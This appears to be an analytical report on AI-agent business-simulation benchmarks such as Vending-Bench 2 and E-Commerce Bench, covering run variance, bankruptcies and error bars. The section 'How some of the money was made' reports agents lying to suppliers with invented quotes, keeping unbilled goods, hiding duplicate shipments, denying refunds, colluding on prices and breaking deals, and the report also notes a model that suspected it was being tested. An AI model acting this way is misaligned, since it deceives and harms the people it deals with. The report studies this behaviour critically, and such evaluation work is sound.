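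An agent can also repeat the same mistake within one run. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. The program rejected all four requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, the agent made the same four requests and the same correction. A habit like this, if it recurs in every run, could lower the average without adding much to the spread between runs.

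### MerchantBench and the choice of agent framework

The coefficients of variation in MerchantBench cover an even wider range. Shi, Tao and colleagues report 3.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal ReAct framework and 55.1% for Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, the framework with more tools for planning and memory. Sol's standard deviation was about 1,350 yuan on an average of 40,890, and Qwen3.7-Max's was about 32,800 yuan on an average of 59,460.

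Sol's runs show that random orders, refunds and supplier problems don't have to produce large differences over a year, even in a store that starts with little cash. Sol kept all 50 listings filled, so no single product mattered much. Qwen3.7-Max was much less active. A neglected store might be more exposed to luck because nobody replaces a product when it starts to fail, but three runs are too few to establish that this was the reason.

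On average across the eight models, final net assets were 53.3% higher with the Hermes framework than with ReAct, and the number of orders was 71.2% higher. Qwen3.7-Max gained the most, at 187.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 11.5%, and only Kimi K2.6 did worse, by 4.1%.

The framework can change how much a model's runs vary, although it isn't itself a source of variance when every run uses the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol was less consistent in Hermes than in ReAct, though it earned 29% more on average. Opus 4.8 had the lowest coefficient of variation of any model in Hermes, at 10.0%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's must have been at least that high, which is three times its figure in ReAct.

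The runs may have differed partly because Hermes lets an agent write and revise its own operating instructions. Sol wrote instructions in all three of its runs and revised them 9, 15 and 7 times, so each run followed somewhat different instructions. Writing and revising instructions could increase both profits and variance, but the researchers did not test the effect separately.

A score in any of these benchmarks depends on the framework as well as the model. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 did worse in Anthropic's Claude Code than in a minimal framework written by Chen and colleagues, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day in the ready-made frameworks. The researchers suspect that the instructions built into these products, which are meant for software engineering, were a poor fit for running a company.

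### Criticism of the simulated suppliers

In both versions of Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' e-mails. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to this for two reasons. Randomness in the model's output can change a supplier's prices between runs, so two agents that negotiate equally well may pay different amounts. The supplier is also "persuadable", so an eloquent agent could talk it into selling below its own minimum price. The benchmark would then partly measure how well one language model can manipulate another.

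Chen and colleagues similarly warn that a simulated supplier can reward an agent for promises the agent could never keep. For example, an agent might win a discount by promising huge future orders that it never places.

Agents lie in these negotiations, and Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. If the simulated suppliers believe such claims too easily, dishonest models will look like better traders than they are.

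The two objections call for different remedies. Researchers can reduce noise by averaging more runs. If supplier luck alone gave single runs a standard deviation of $500, the average of five runs would have a standard deviation of about $224, and the average of 20 runs about $112. More runs would not correct for manipulation, because a model that talks its suppliers into an unrealistic discount every time will have an inflated average over any number of runs.

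Fan and colleagues address this by letting fixed rules decide every price and acceptance, while a language model only puts the decision into words. If the wording misstates the price, the program refuses the deal. This makes it much harder to talk a supplier below its minimum, but results can still vary widely between runs, as they do in E-Commerce Bench, where the whole market follows fixed rules. Together with the evidence from AutoVend, this suggests that simulated suppliers are not the main cause of the variation, although they may well add to it in Vending-Bench.

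There is also a good case for unpredictable suppliers. Andon Labs based the difficult suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 on its experience with real vending machines, and an agent that copes only with suppliers who follow fixed rules might fail with real ones. A test of how an agent would do in business should therefore include variation between suppliers, which is a problem mainly when ranking two similar models with only five runs each.

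The defense is weaker against the charge of manipulation. A discount won with an invented quote isn't necessarily unrealistic, since people fall for bluffs too. But a real wholesaler loses money on every sale below cost and soon notices when promised orders don't arrive, while a language model playing one has no money at stake and may not keep track of old promises. Andon Labs runs both real and simulated vending businesses, so it could compare the discounts that the same agents obtain in each. If the simulated discounts were much larger, a minimum price enforced by the program would remove the most unrealistic deals and still leave the suppliers unpredictable.

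## Whether higher averages brought fewer collapses

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in the first Vending-Bench but sold nothing in one run. Later models were steadier in the same simulation. In Andon Labs' results for 2025, Grok 4's worst run ended at about $3,333 and GPT-5's at about $2,690, both well above the $844 of the one person tested. Grok 4's worst run reached 71% of its average, compared with 21% for Sonnet.

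In the newer simulations, averages and worst runs often don't improve together like this, so it is useful to report both.

### The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard

Andon Labs prints a ± figure beside each average on Vending-Bench 2. The table shows the ten leading models in September 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Mean balance | ± | ± as a share of the mean | Lowest possible worst run |
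|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 7% | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 19% | $2,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 11% | $6,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 14% | $4,300 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | 18% | $2,600 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | 13% | $4,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | 17% | $2,500 |
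| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | 18% | $2,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | 5% | $5,900 |

The leaderboard doesn't define the ±. It could be the standard deviation of the runs or the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. If it is a standard error from five runs, Opus 5's standard deviation is about $4,700 rather than $2,094.

The number of runs is also uncertain. The leaderboard lists its figures as averages across five runs, and Epoch AI copies both the figures and the run count. But a September post by Andon Labs shows the same averages for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in a chart labeled six runs per model. Six is certain only for the three models that the post introduced, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5.

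Even so, the published figures rule out bankruptcy among the top ten. The last column assumes five runs and takes the ± as a standard error, the reading that allows the most scatter. For a given amount of scatter, the worst run is lowest when the other four finish with the same amount. If those four each end *d* dollars above the mean, the fifth ends 4*d* below it. The squared differences add up to 4*d*² + 16*d*², or 20*d*². Dividing by four gives 5*d*², so the standard deviation is √5 × *d*, and dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of *d*. The worst of five runs therefore can't be more than four times the ± below the mean.

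With six runs, the limit becomes five times the ±, which lowers the floor for Opus 5 to about $700. That is still more than the $500 an agent starts with, and a bankrupt agent would have had almost nothing. Andon Labs says the best models stay active all year, so it is unlikely that an agent earned several thousand dollars by the summer and then stopped working.

Among these ten models, a higher average did not bring steadier results. GPT-5.6 Terra, in tenth place, has the smallest ± relative to its mean, and Opus 5, in second, has the largest. (The leaderboard can also rank models by geometric mean, which penalizes very bad runs more heavily.)

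A very low average does indicate repeated failure. Grok 4.3 averaged $35 across five runs, for a total of $175. Unless an account can go below zero, no run ended with more than $175, so each lost at least $325 of its opening $500.

Scores have continued to rise since the table was compiled. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and cost $104 a run in model fees, compared with $810 a run for GPT-6 Astra. In November, 新智元 reported $16,484 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which put it ahead of Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, the model that suspected its suppliers and customers were part of a test, averaged $9,628, well short of the leaders but up from $5,422 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

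### Bankruptcies among 18 online sellers

Fan and colleagues report how often each model went bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench, so the models' rankings by average result and by bankruptcy rate can be compared directly. An agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online stores for a year. It has to buy stock in advance, and about a quarter of its 576 potential suppliers are fraudulent. Customers' payments are held in escrow for nine days and then stay in a platform wallet until the agent transfers them to its bank account. A run ends in bankruptcy after ten consecutive mornings with a negative bank balance. Each of the 18 models ran five times in the same world.

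The score counts money in the bank, the wallet and escrow, but not unsold stock. The table shows ten of the 18 models. The last column gives the largest fall in a business's total assets as a share of their peak, averaged over the runs.

| Rank by mean | Model | Mean final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Bankrupt runs | Largest fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 0 of 5 | 28% |
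| 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 188 | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 | 702 | 689 | 2 of 5 | 59% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 231 | 0 of 5 | 13% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 111 | 0 of 5 | 19% |
| 9 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 266 | 2 of 5 | 59% |
| 13 | Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 134 | 0 of 5 | 43% |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 130 | 2 of 5 | 69% |
| 16 | Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 14 | 0 of 5 | 38% |
| 18 | Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 11 | 4 of 5 | 98% |

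Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, all from four models that ranked 3rd, 9th, 14th and 18th by mean assets. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between high mean assets and few bankruptcies is only about 0.19, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

GPT-5.5 ranked high by average result but low at avoiding bankruptcy. Two of its five runs went bankrupt, both on day 17, before any revenue had cleared escrow. If those two finished with close to nothing, the other three must have averaged about 1.17 million yuan, well above the average for Fable 5, the model in second place.

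Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have almost the same mean, but Opus 4.6 went bankrupt twice and Opus 4.7 never did. This implies that Opus 4.6 averaged about 430,000 yuan in the runs it survived, two-thirds more than Opus 4.7's average.

One reason is that spare cash protects a business but doesn't help it grow. Fan and colleagues found that three models kept more than 15,000 yuan in the bank throughout every run, and these came 6th, 10th and 11th. The two highest earners, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. Spending nearly everything on stock evidently worked for them, but it can bankrupt an agent that buys too much before its first payments arrive.

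Some of the trouble came from failing to move available money rather than from a bold strategy. Across all the runs, agents had a negative bank balance on 177 mornings. On 66 of those mornings, the platform wallet held enough money to cover the shortfall, and the agent only had to transfer it. No tool reports how many mornings in a row the account has been overdrawn, so an agent must keep count itself or, better, avoid overdrafts altogether.

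A model can also have very poor runs without going bankrupt. Qwen3.7-Max ended one run with 358,790 yuan and another with 6,290, in the second case losing 94% of its starting money without triggering the bankruptcy rule. Its worst run finished below every run by Qwen3.6-Plus, whose average was less than a third of Qwen3.7-Max's. Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt and had the second-smallest standard deviation of the 18 models, but it lost 30% of its starting money on average.

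Within each developer's models, newer releases tended to earn more and go bankrupt less often, though ranking all 18 models together hides this. GPT-5.6 Sol earned twice as much as GPT-5.5 and had no bankruptcies. Claude Opus 4.8 earned more than Opus 4.6 and went bankrupt less often. Among the Qwen models, only the oldest went bankrupt, and each newer release earned more.

### Rival companies and software startups

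In CEO Arena, where eight companies share one market, the two rankings agree much more closely. Yan and colleagues recorded 24 results for each of eight language-model agents and for a rule-based program. Each company starts with $500,000 and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max were the only agents with a positive average, and none of their 72 results was a bankruptcy. Doubao Seed 1.8 had the worst average, a loss of about $435,000, and went bankrupt nine times. The rank correlation between the average score and the bankruptcy rate is about 0.85.

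In one exception, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about $120,000 on average but never went bankrupt, while DeepSeek V4 Flash lost slightly less and went bankrupt once. Of the 216 results, 145 were losses and only 16 were bankruptcies, so an agent with no bankruptcies could still have lost money in every run. Each agent's 24 results are also far from independent, because they come from only three seeds and largely the same group of rivals.

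Bankruptcy was far more common in CEO-Bench, where an agent runs a software startup alone for 500 days. The 16 models that Chen and colleagues tested went bankrupt in 25 of 48 runs. Claude Fable 5 had the best run, at $12.6 million, but it went bankrupt in one other run, around day 385.

Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, but their figures are also enough to rank the top three by mean if a bankrupt run counts as zero. Fable 5's mean is at least $4.2 million, whatever happened in its remaining run. GPT-5.6 Sol's is about $3.8 million, from one successful run that ended with $11.3 million, and Claude Opus 4.8's is between $0.8 million and $1.6 million. No other model ended any run with more than $365,346, so these three have the highest means, and each went bankrupt at least once.

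Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 completed all their runs, but even their best runs ended with 37%, 8% and 4% of the opening $1 million, respectively. Caution didn't guarantee survival. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to cut spending and protect its cash. It ended that run with about $71,000 and went bankrupt in another.

The rank correlation between best-run cash and avoiding bankruptcy is about 0.66 across the 16 models, but it falls to 0.18 without the four that went bankrupt in every run. Some of the correlation is inevitable, because a model that never completes a run ranks at the bottom on both measures. Among models that completed at least one run, a higher best-run balance is only weakly related to how often they went bankrupt.

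Two of the richest runs also ended with companies that had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly but had none left by day 420. Opus 4.8 had none midway through its best run. Chen and colleagues describe Opus 4.8 as harvesting the business after its early growth, which may be a sensible way to maximize cash by a fixed date. But if an agent stops attracting customers long before the end, its final balance mostly reflects what it earned earlier. Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week.

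The YC-Bench paper gives less detail about individual failures. Each of 12 models ran a startup on three seeds, starting with $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 more than $1 million. Five models made a profit on average, but He and colleagues describe only three as consistently profitable, presumably the three named here. The other seven lost money on average, and several went bankrupt on at least one seed. The models with the highest averages therefore seem to have been reliable too.

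About a third of the clients in YC-Bench are dishonest. They offer attractive fees, then increase the work after the agent accepts, so that it almost certainly misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the fee. These clients account for 47% of bankruptcies. An agent sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad, so if it doesn't write down which clients cheated it, it will probably work for them again. Good note-taking was the strongest predictor of success. It can both raise profits and prevent bankruptcy, which would help explain why the two go together in this simulation.

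### The same model in different simulations

Several models appear in more than one of these benchmarks. The table compares their results in E-Commerce Bench and CEO-Bench, with final money shown as a multiple of the starting amount. The E-Commerce Bench figures are means, while the CEO-Bench figures are from each model's best run.

| | E-Commerce Bench, mean | Bankrupt | CEO-Bench, best run | Bankrupt |
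|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3 | 0 of 5 | 11.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.1 | 0 of 5 | 12.6 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.0 | 2 of 5 | 0.03 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 0 of 5 | 2.4 | 1 of 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.9 | 0 of 5 | 0.08 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.7 | 0 of 5 | 0.37 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.7 | 0 of 5 | 0.04 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also had no bankruptcies in CEO Arena, so its two failures in CEO-Bench don't reflect a failure rate that stays the same across businesses. GLM-5.1 more than doubled its money in the online stores but went bankrupt in every startup run. GPT-5.4 was among the best models in YC-Bench but went bankrupt in every run of EnterpriseArena, the lending company simulation.

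Differences in the rules must account for some of this. Stores in E-Commerce Bench get ten mornings to correct an overdraft, whereas a startup in CEO-Bench fails as soon as its cash falls below zero. The agent frameworks also differ, and three runs is a very small sample. A bankruptcy rate is therefore best read as describing a model in a particular business and at a given level of difficulty.

Ranking the eight models in the table by bankruptcies alone would put three models first, because they never went bankrupt in either simulation. They are also the only three that completed every CEO-Bench run but ended with less than 40% of their starting money. Kimi K2.6 lost money in both simulations.

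### How some of the money was made

Some of the highest balances in Vending-Bench came partly from dishonest dealing. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda and asked to pay $1.00, but the supplier refused. According to Andon Labs, the agent then falsely told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. For a soda that sells at $2.40, that would raise the profit by a third, from $1.05 to $1.40.

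Supplier prices matter a lot in this simulation. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods, and Andon Labs attributed Fable 5.2's low score only partly to risk aversion. An agent that lies to get a discount on every order could gain a large advantage without managing its stock any better.

Other agents saved money after the goods arrived. GPT-6 Sol kept products that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of concealing duplicate shipments into its notes, and it refused most customers' refunds. Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, as TechRepublic reports.

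This behavior has fluctuated across versions. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deception by Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, an improvement in Opus 4.8, and a return toward the earlier behavior in Fable 5. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

Price-fixing requires competitors, so it occurs in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location. Each agent can win customers by charging less than the others, but if they all do so, they all earn less per item. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other without colluding, and their average balances were 12% to 27% lower than in their solo runs. Agreeing on a minimum price can prevent some of that loss, but it also gives each agent an incentive to secretly charge less and take its rivals' customers.

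Games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 included both collusion and broken agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents e-mailed one another under pseudonyms and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* counts 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, far more than by the other models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but continued to lie to suppliers.

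Andon Labs lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average in the solo runs on its main leaderboard, but Vending Times and TechRepublic both misreport it as the model's average in these competitive games. Opus 5 had no rivals in the solo runs, so broken price agreements can't have contributed to that figure, though invented quotes and unpaid refunds could have.

Andon Labs has not measured how much any of this conduct added to the balances, and comparing models doesn't settle the question. By Andon Labs' account, GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet it averaged more than GPT-6 Sol, which did, so high scores evidently don't require deception. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and averaged $9,235, less than GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and several other models. Researchers could measure the effect of deception by rerunning the same models with suppliers who ask for proof of a competing offer and customers who can reclaim their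 money through their bank.

A real wholesaler might share information with another or stop supplying a customer who keeps goods without paying for them, and a price cartel would be illegal in San Francisco, where the simulated machines are located. Without such checks, a balance partly reflects what an agent can get away with. Profiting from lies still shows that an agent can obtain money, but GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 is better evidence of business skill than a similar balance earned with false quotes.

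An agent can also be cheated and still finish with a high balance. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in E-Commerce Bench, yet Fan and colleagues found that 18% of its spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers, which put it 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 lost almost nothing to fraud and bargained best, but came eighth in earnings. Sol traded enough to absorb mistakes that might have ruined a smaller business.

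## What one person and five runs can show

On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard of September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranks second with an average of $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 third with $10,937. The $245 difference may be real, or Opus 5 may have had slightly luckier runs. Each average is only an estimate of the model's true average, which would take a very large number of runs to measure closely.

### The margin of error for five runs

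A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured average. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true average. For five runs, the formula is:

mean ± 2.776 × (standard deviation ÷ √5)

The part in parentheses is the standard error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing it beside every average and multiplies it by 1.96 to get the interval. That multiplier suits tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the larger multiplier allows for this. With 1.96, a supposed 95% interval from five runs would contain the true average only about 88% of the time.

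Andon Labs reports ±$2,094 for Opus 5 but doesn't define the ±. If it is the standard deviation, the interval is about ±$2,600, or $8,600 to $13,800. If it is the standard error, the interval is about ±$5,800, or $5,400 to $17,000. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist for research papers, under which researchers should state whether their error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. Fan and colleagues do this for E-Commerce Bench and also plot every run.

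To compare two models, Miller combines their standard errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. The table applies this to the top three models, with a multiplier of 2.3 to 2.5 because each comparison uses ten runs.

| | Gap | 95% interval if ± is the standard deviation | 95% interval if ± is the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 over Claude Opus 4.7 | $245 | −$2,400 to +$2,800 | −$5,600 to +$6,100 |
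| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5 | $4,333 | +$1,800 to +$6,900 | −$1,400 to +$10,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 4.7 | $4,578 | +$2,900 to +$6,200 | +$900 to +$8,300 |

Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is indistinguishable from chance. If the two models had the same true average, a gap at least that large would still appear in over 80% of such comparisons. TechRepublic reported Opus 5's average as a record, but the data don't establish that it is better than Opus 4.7 at this task.

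GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is clear only if the ± is a standard deviation. Even then, it is the only one of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten that chance can't easily explain. Astra's lead over Opus 4.7 is clear either way, because Opus 4.7's runs varied less. A sixth run per model would narrow the intervals slightly but wouldn't change these conclusions.

Miller also advises researchers to calculate beforehand how many runs they need to detect a difference they care about. Suppose two models' results vary from run to run as much as those of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7, and their true averages are $1,000 apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need about 45 runs of each model if the ± is a standard deviation, and about 230 if it is a standard error.

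Researchers can sometimes use fewer runs if they test both models in the same simulated worlds and compare their results in each world, because luck that affects both models equally cancels out. This would help less in a simulation like AutoVend, where most of the variation between runs seems to come from the agents' own decisions.

Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over the person in the first Vending-Bench is less certain than it looks. Backlund and Petersson don't report Sonnet's standard deviation, but two of its five runs ended below $500 while the average was $2,218, so the standard deviation must be at least about $1,575. The narrowest possible confidence interval therefore runs from about $260 to $4,180, which includes the person's $844. This comparison treats the $844 as exact, because one run can't show how much the person's results would vary.

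*MANGO Arena*, the factory management game, shows how far a small set of runs can mislead. The researchers played three games with a model called Luna under normal conditions and three in which a fire disrupted the supply chain, then repeated all six with the same prompts, seeds and settings. They measured how strongly the factory amplified swings in customer demand. In the first round, average amplification was almost the same without the fire (63.6) as with it (59.5). In the second, it was 17.1 without the fire and 99.4 with it, so the fire seemed to increase amplification nearly sixfold. Failed tool calls had affected some of the first round's normal games but none of the games with a fire, yet amplification in one of the fire games still went from 6.9 to 113.4 on the repeat.

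### Why collapses make the interval unreliable

The formula works best when results scatter fairly evenly on both sides of the average, as in a normal distribution (a bell curve). Occasional collapses make the scatter uneven. For example, if an agent finishes nine runs in ten with about $12,000, give or take $500, and one in ten with nothing, its true average is $10,800.

If each run has a 10% chance of collapsing, five runs will include no collapse 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The researchers then calculate a narrow interval, roughly $11,400 to $12,600, that misses the true average. If one run collapses, the interval widens to about $2,900 to $16,300, which contains the true average but is too wide to be much use. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true average only about 41% of the time.

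A symmetric interval can also include impossible results. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs in E-Commerce Bench went bankrupt, and its interval extends from about −153,000 to 1.56 million yuan, although a bankrupt business ends with roughly nothing. The checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* warns against this kind of error bar.

Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, builds an interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. It can't solve this problem, because five successful runs contain no collapse to draw. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several methods on simulated pass-or-fail results and found that bootstrap and normal-distribution intervals were both too narrow for small samples.

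### Comparing a worst run with an only run

In the first Vending-Bench, the person had one run and each model had five, which favors the person when worst results are compared. If results follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, while a single result is on average at the mean.

Suppose a person and a model are equally good and equally steady, both averaging $2,000 with a standard deviation of $500. If the person plays once and the model plays five times, the person's only run will end at $2,000 on average, and the model's worst run at about $1,420. The person will look more reliable because of this $580 gap, which comes only from the difference in the number of runs. Running the model more times would make the comparison even less fair, since the lowest of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or $770, below the mean.

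Whatever the distribution of scores, if the person and the model are equally good, each of the six runs is equally likely to be the lowest, so the person has a five-in-six chance of beating the model's worst run. In the first Vending-Bench, the person beat each of the nine models' worst run. If the person and all nine models had been equally good, and every model had really had five runs, this would still have happened about 58% of the time.

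Comparing the person's run with a typical model run is fairer, for example by counting how many of the model's runs beat it. At most three of Sonnet's five runs did. All five of Grok 4's did, since the lowest ended at about $3,333. But if the person and Grok 4 were equally good, the person would have a one-in-six chance of finishing last of the six runs. The fourfold difference in money makes bad luck less plausible, but ranking one human run against five model runs can't give stronger evidence than that one-in-six chance. With five human runs, the chance of all five finishing below all five model runs would be 1 in 252 if the person and the model were equally good.

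### How many collapses can go unseen

When none of a model's runs collapses, its true collapse rate could still be well above zero. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model completes all five of its runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 45%. A model that fails that often would still complete five runs in a row about one time in twenty.

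| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | The person in the first Vending-Bench |
| 2 | 78% | The two finance professionals in EnterpriseArena |
| 3 | 63% | Gemini 3.5 Flash in CEO-Bench |
| 5 | 45% | Claude Opus 4.7 in E-Commerce Bench |
| 6 | 39% | A model with six clean runs on Vending-Bench 2 |
| 24 | 12% | GPT-6 Astra in CEO Arena, if its results were independent |
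| 59 | 5% | None |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rates are probably much lower. Few people would believe that the Vending-Bench participant had close to a 95% chance of failure, but they would be relying on what they know about people, because one run rules out very little.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for small samples, which starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. When no run fails, it gives the same bound as the formula above would with one extra run, which is 39% for five runs and 78% for one. It therefore still shows uncertainty in this case, whereas the usual standard error for a rate is zero.

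Small samples also make it hard to compare failure rates. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two of five runs and Opus 4.7 in none. If two bankruptcies were assigned at random among the ten runs, both would go to the same model 44% of the time, so this is poor evidence that Opus 4.7 is safer. Compared with a model that had no bankruptcies, another model would need at least four in five runs for that probability to fall below 5%, and only Qwen3.5-Plus had that many.

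Researchers would need 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 5% of the time, and 299 to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. On Vending-Bench 2, 59 runs would cost about $6,100 in model fees for GPT-6 Sol and $47,800 for GPT-6 Astra.

Claude Opus 5 might cost more. *Claude Opus 5 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) gives its price as $25 per million output tokens. Andon Labs says a typical run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens. At that price, a run would cost $1,500 to $2,500, and 59 runs would cost about $90,000 to $150,000. But the token count may be too high. The simulation charges agents $100 per million output tokens, so 60 million would cost an agent $6,000, which is more than many of them earn. The count may include text that the model only reads, which is much cheaper.

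Short runs may be a cheaper way to look for early collapses. Some runs fail within three weeks, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest and the two in which GPT-5.5 went bankrupt. Fifty-nine runs of 30 simulated days total 1,770 days, slightly fewer than the 1,825 in five year-long runs. For about the same money, researchers could therefore get either a rough measure of a year's earnings or a fairly good test for failure in the first month. The short runs would miss later failures, such as Claude Fable 5's bankruptcy around day 385 in CEO-Bench, so a developer who can afford it should do both.

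### What a sound human baseline needs

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, ask researchers to recruit enough people, state their expertise, pay them fairly and report how much the results vary. They criticize an image-recognition study that claimed to exceed human performance after testing one person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, also calls for researchers to state how they recruited participants and how the human test differed from the AI test.

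*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that human baselines should be "statistically robust". This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. It formally excludes tests of agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. None of these documents was designed for a simulated business that takes days to run, but their basic requirements are reasonable for such a test too.

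A newer business benchmark, *StoreBench* (2026), comes closer to these standards than the first Vending-Bench did. It reports 33 results from 11 people who said they had experience in e-commerce. The table compares its human baseline with the earlier ones.

| | People | Experience | Runs per person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Vending-Bench | 1 | Not stated | 1 | Stopped after 67 days |
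| EnterpriseArena | 2 | More than 8 and 14 years in finance | 1 | May have helped check the simulator |
| MerchantBench | 3 | None in running an online store | 1 | No figures for each person's final result |
| *StoreBench* | 11 | E-commerce, self-reported | 1 to 10 | Later work went to people who had done well |
| Back Bay Battery | 249 | Business students | 1 | Played at home, some perhaps with AI |

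The number of people needed for a human baseline depends on how much their results vary. In the battery company game, the standard deviation of the students' total revenue was about 32% of the average, so estimating the average to within 20% would take about a dozen people, and to within 10% a little over 40. The students' profits varied far more, so estimating average profit to within 20% would take about 160 people.

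By this measure, two or three people are far too few. The two professionals in EnterpriseArena averaged $152 million, but with only two results the 95% interval is about ±$266 million. In MerchantBench, the people's lead over the models is probably real, but if the standard deviation of their three results was above about 64,000 yuan, the interval around their average would reach down to the best model's average. Shi and colleagues could settle this by publishing the three results. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of human baselines in language tests, recommends publishing individual results so that others can recalculate the baseline and see the best and worst performers.

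Novices are the right comparison for testing whether a model can do what an untrained person can, but testing whether it could replace a shop manager requires shop managers. Cowley and colleagues accept either group, or both, but say that participants should not belong to the research team, because researchers bring their own ideas about how to do the task. The professionals in EnterpriseArena may break this rule.

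Vending-Bench 2 instructs models to maximize their bank balance, so human participants should have a reason to do the same. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on visual puzzles, paid $10 plus a $1 bonus for solving a randomly chosen puzzle and describing the solution adequately. In a business simulation, paying participants a small share of their final balance would work better than offering a prize for the highest score. A prize would encourage them to gamble, and their worst runs would then be poor evidence of how reliable they normally are.

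The human participant in the first Vending-Bench had the same instructions and tools as the models. *StoreBench* gave people the agents' operations as web pages and forms, with the same limits on how many they could use. People could also freely look back at their history and reread pages, to substitute for the text a model keeps in its context. They read a briefing that included some starting strategies, and most also did a short practice task. This would favor the people if the agents didn't get equivalent advice.

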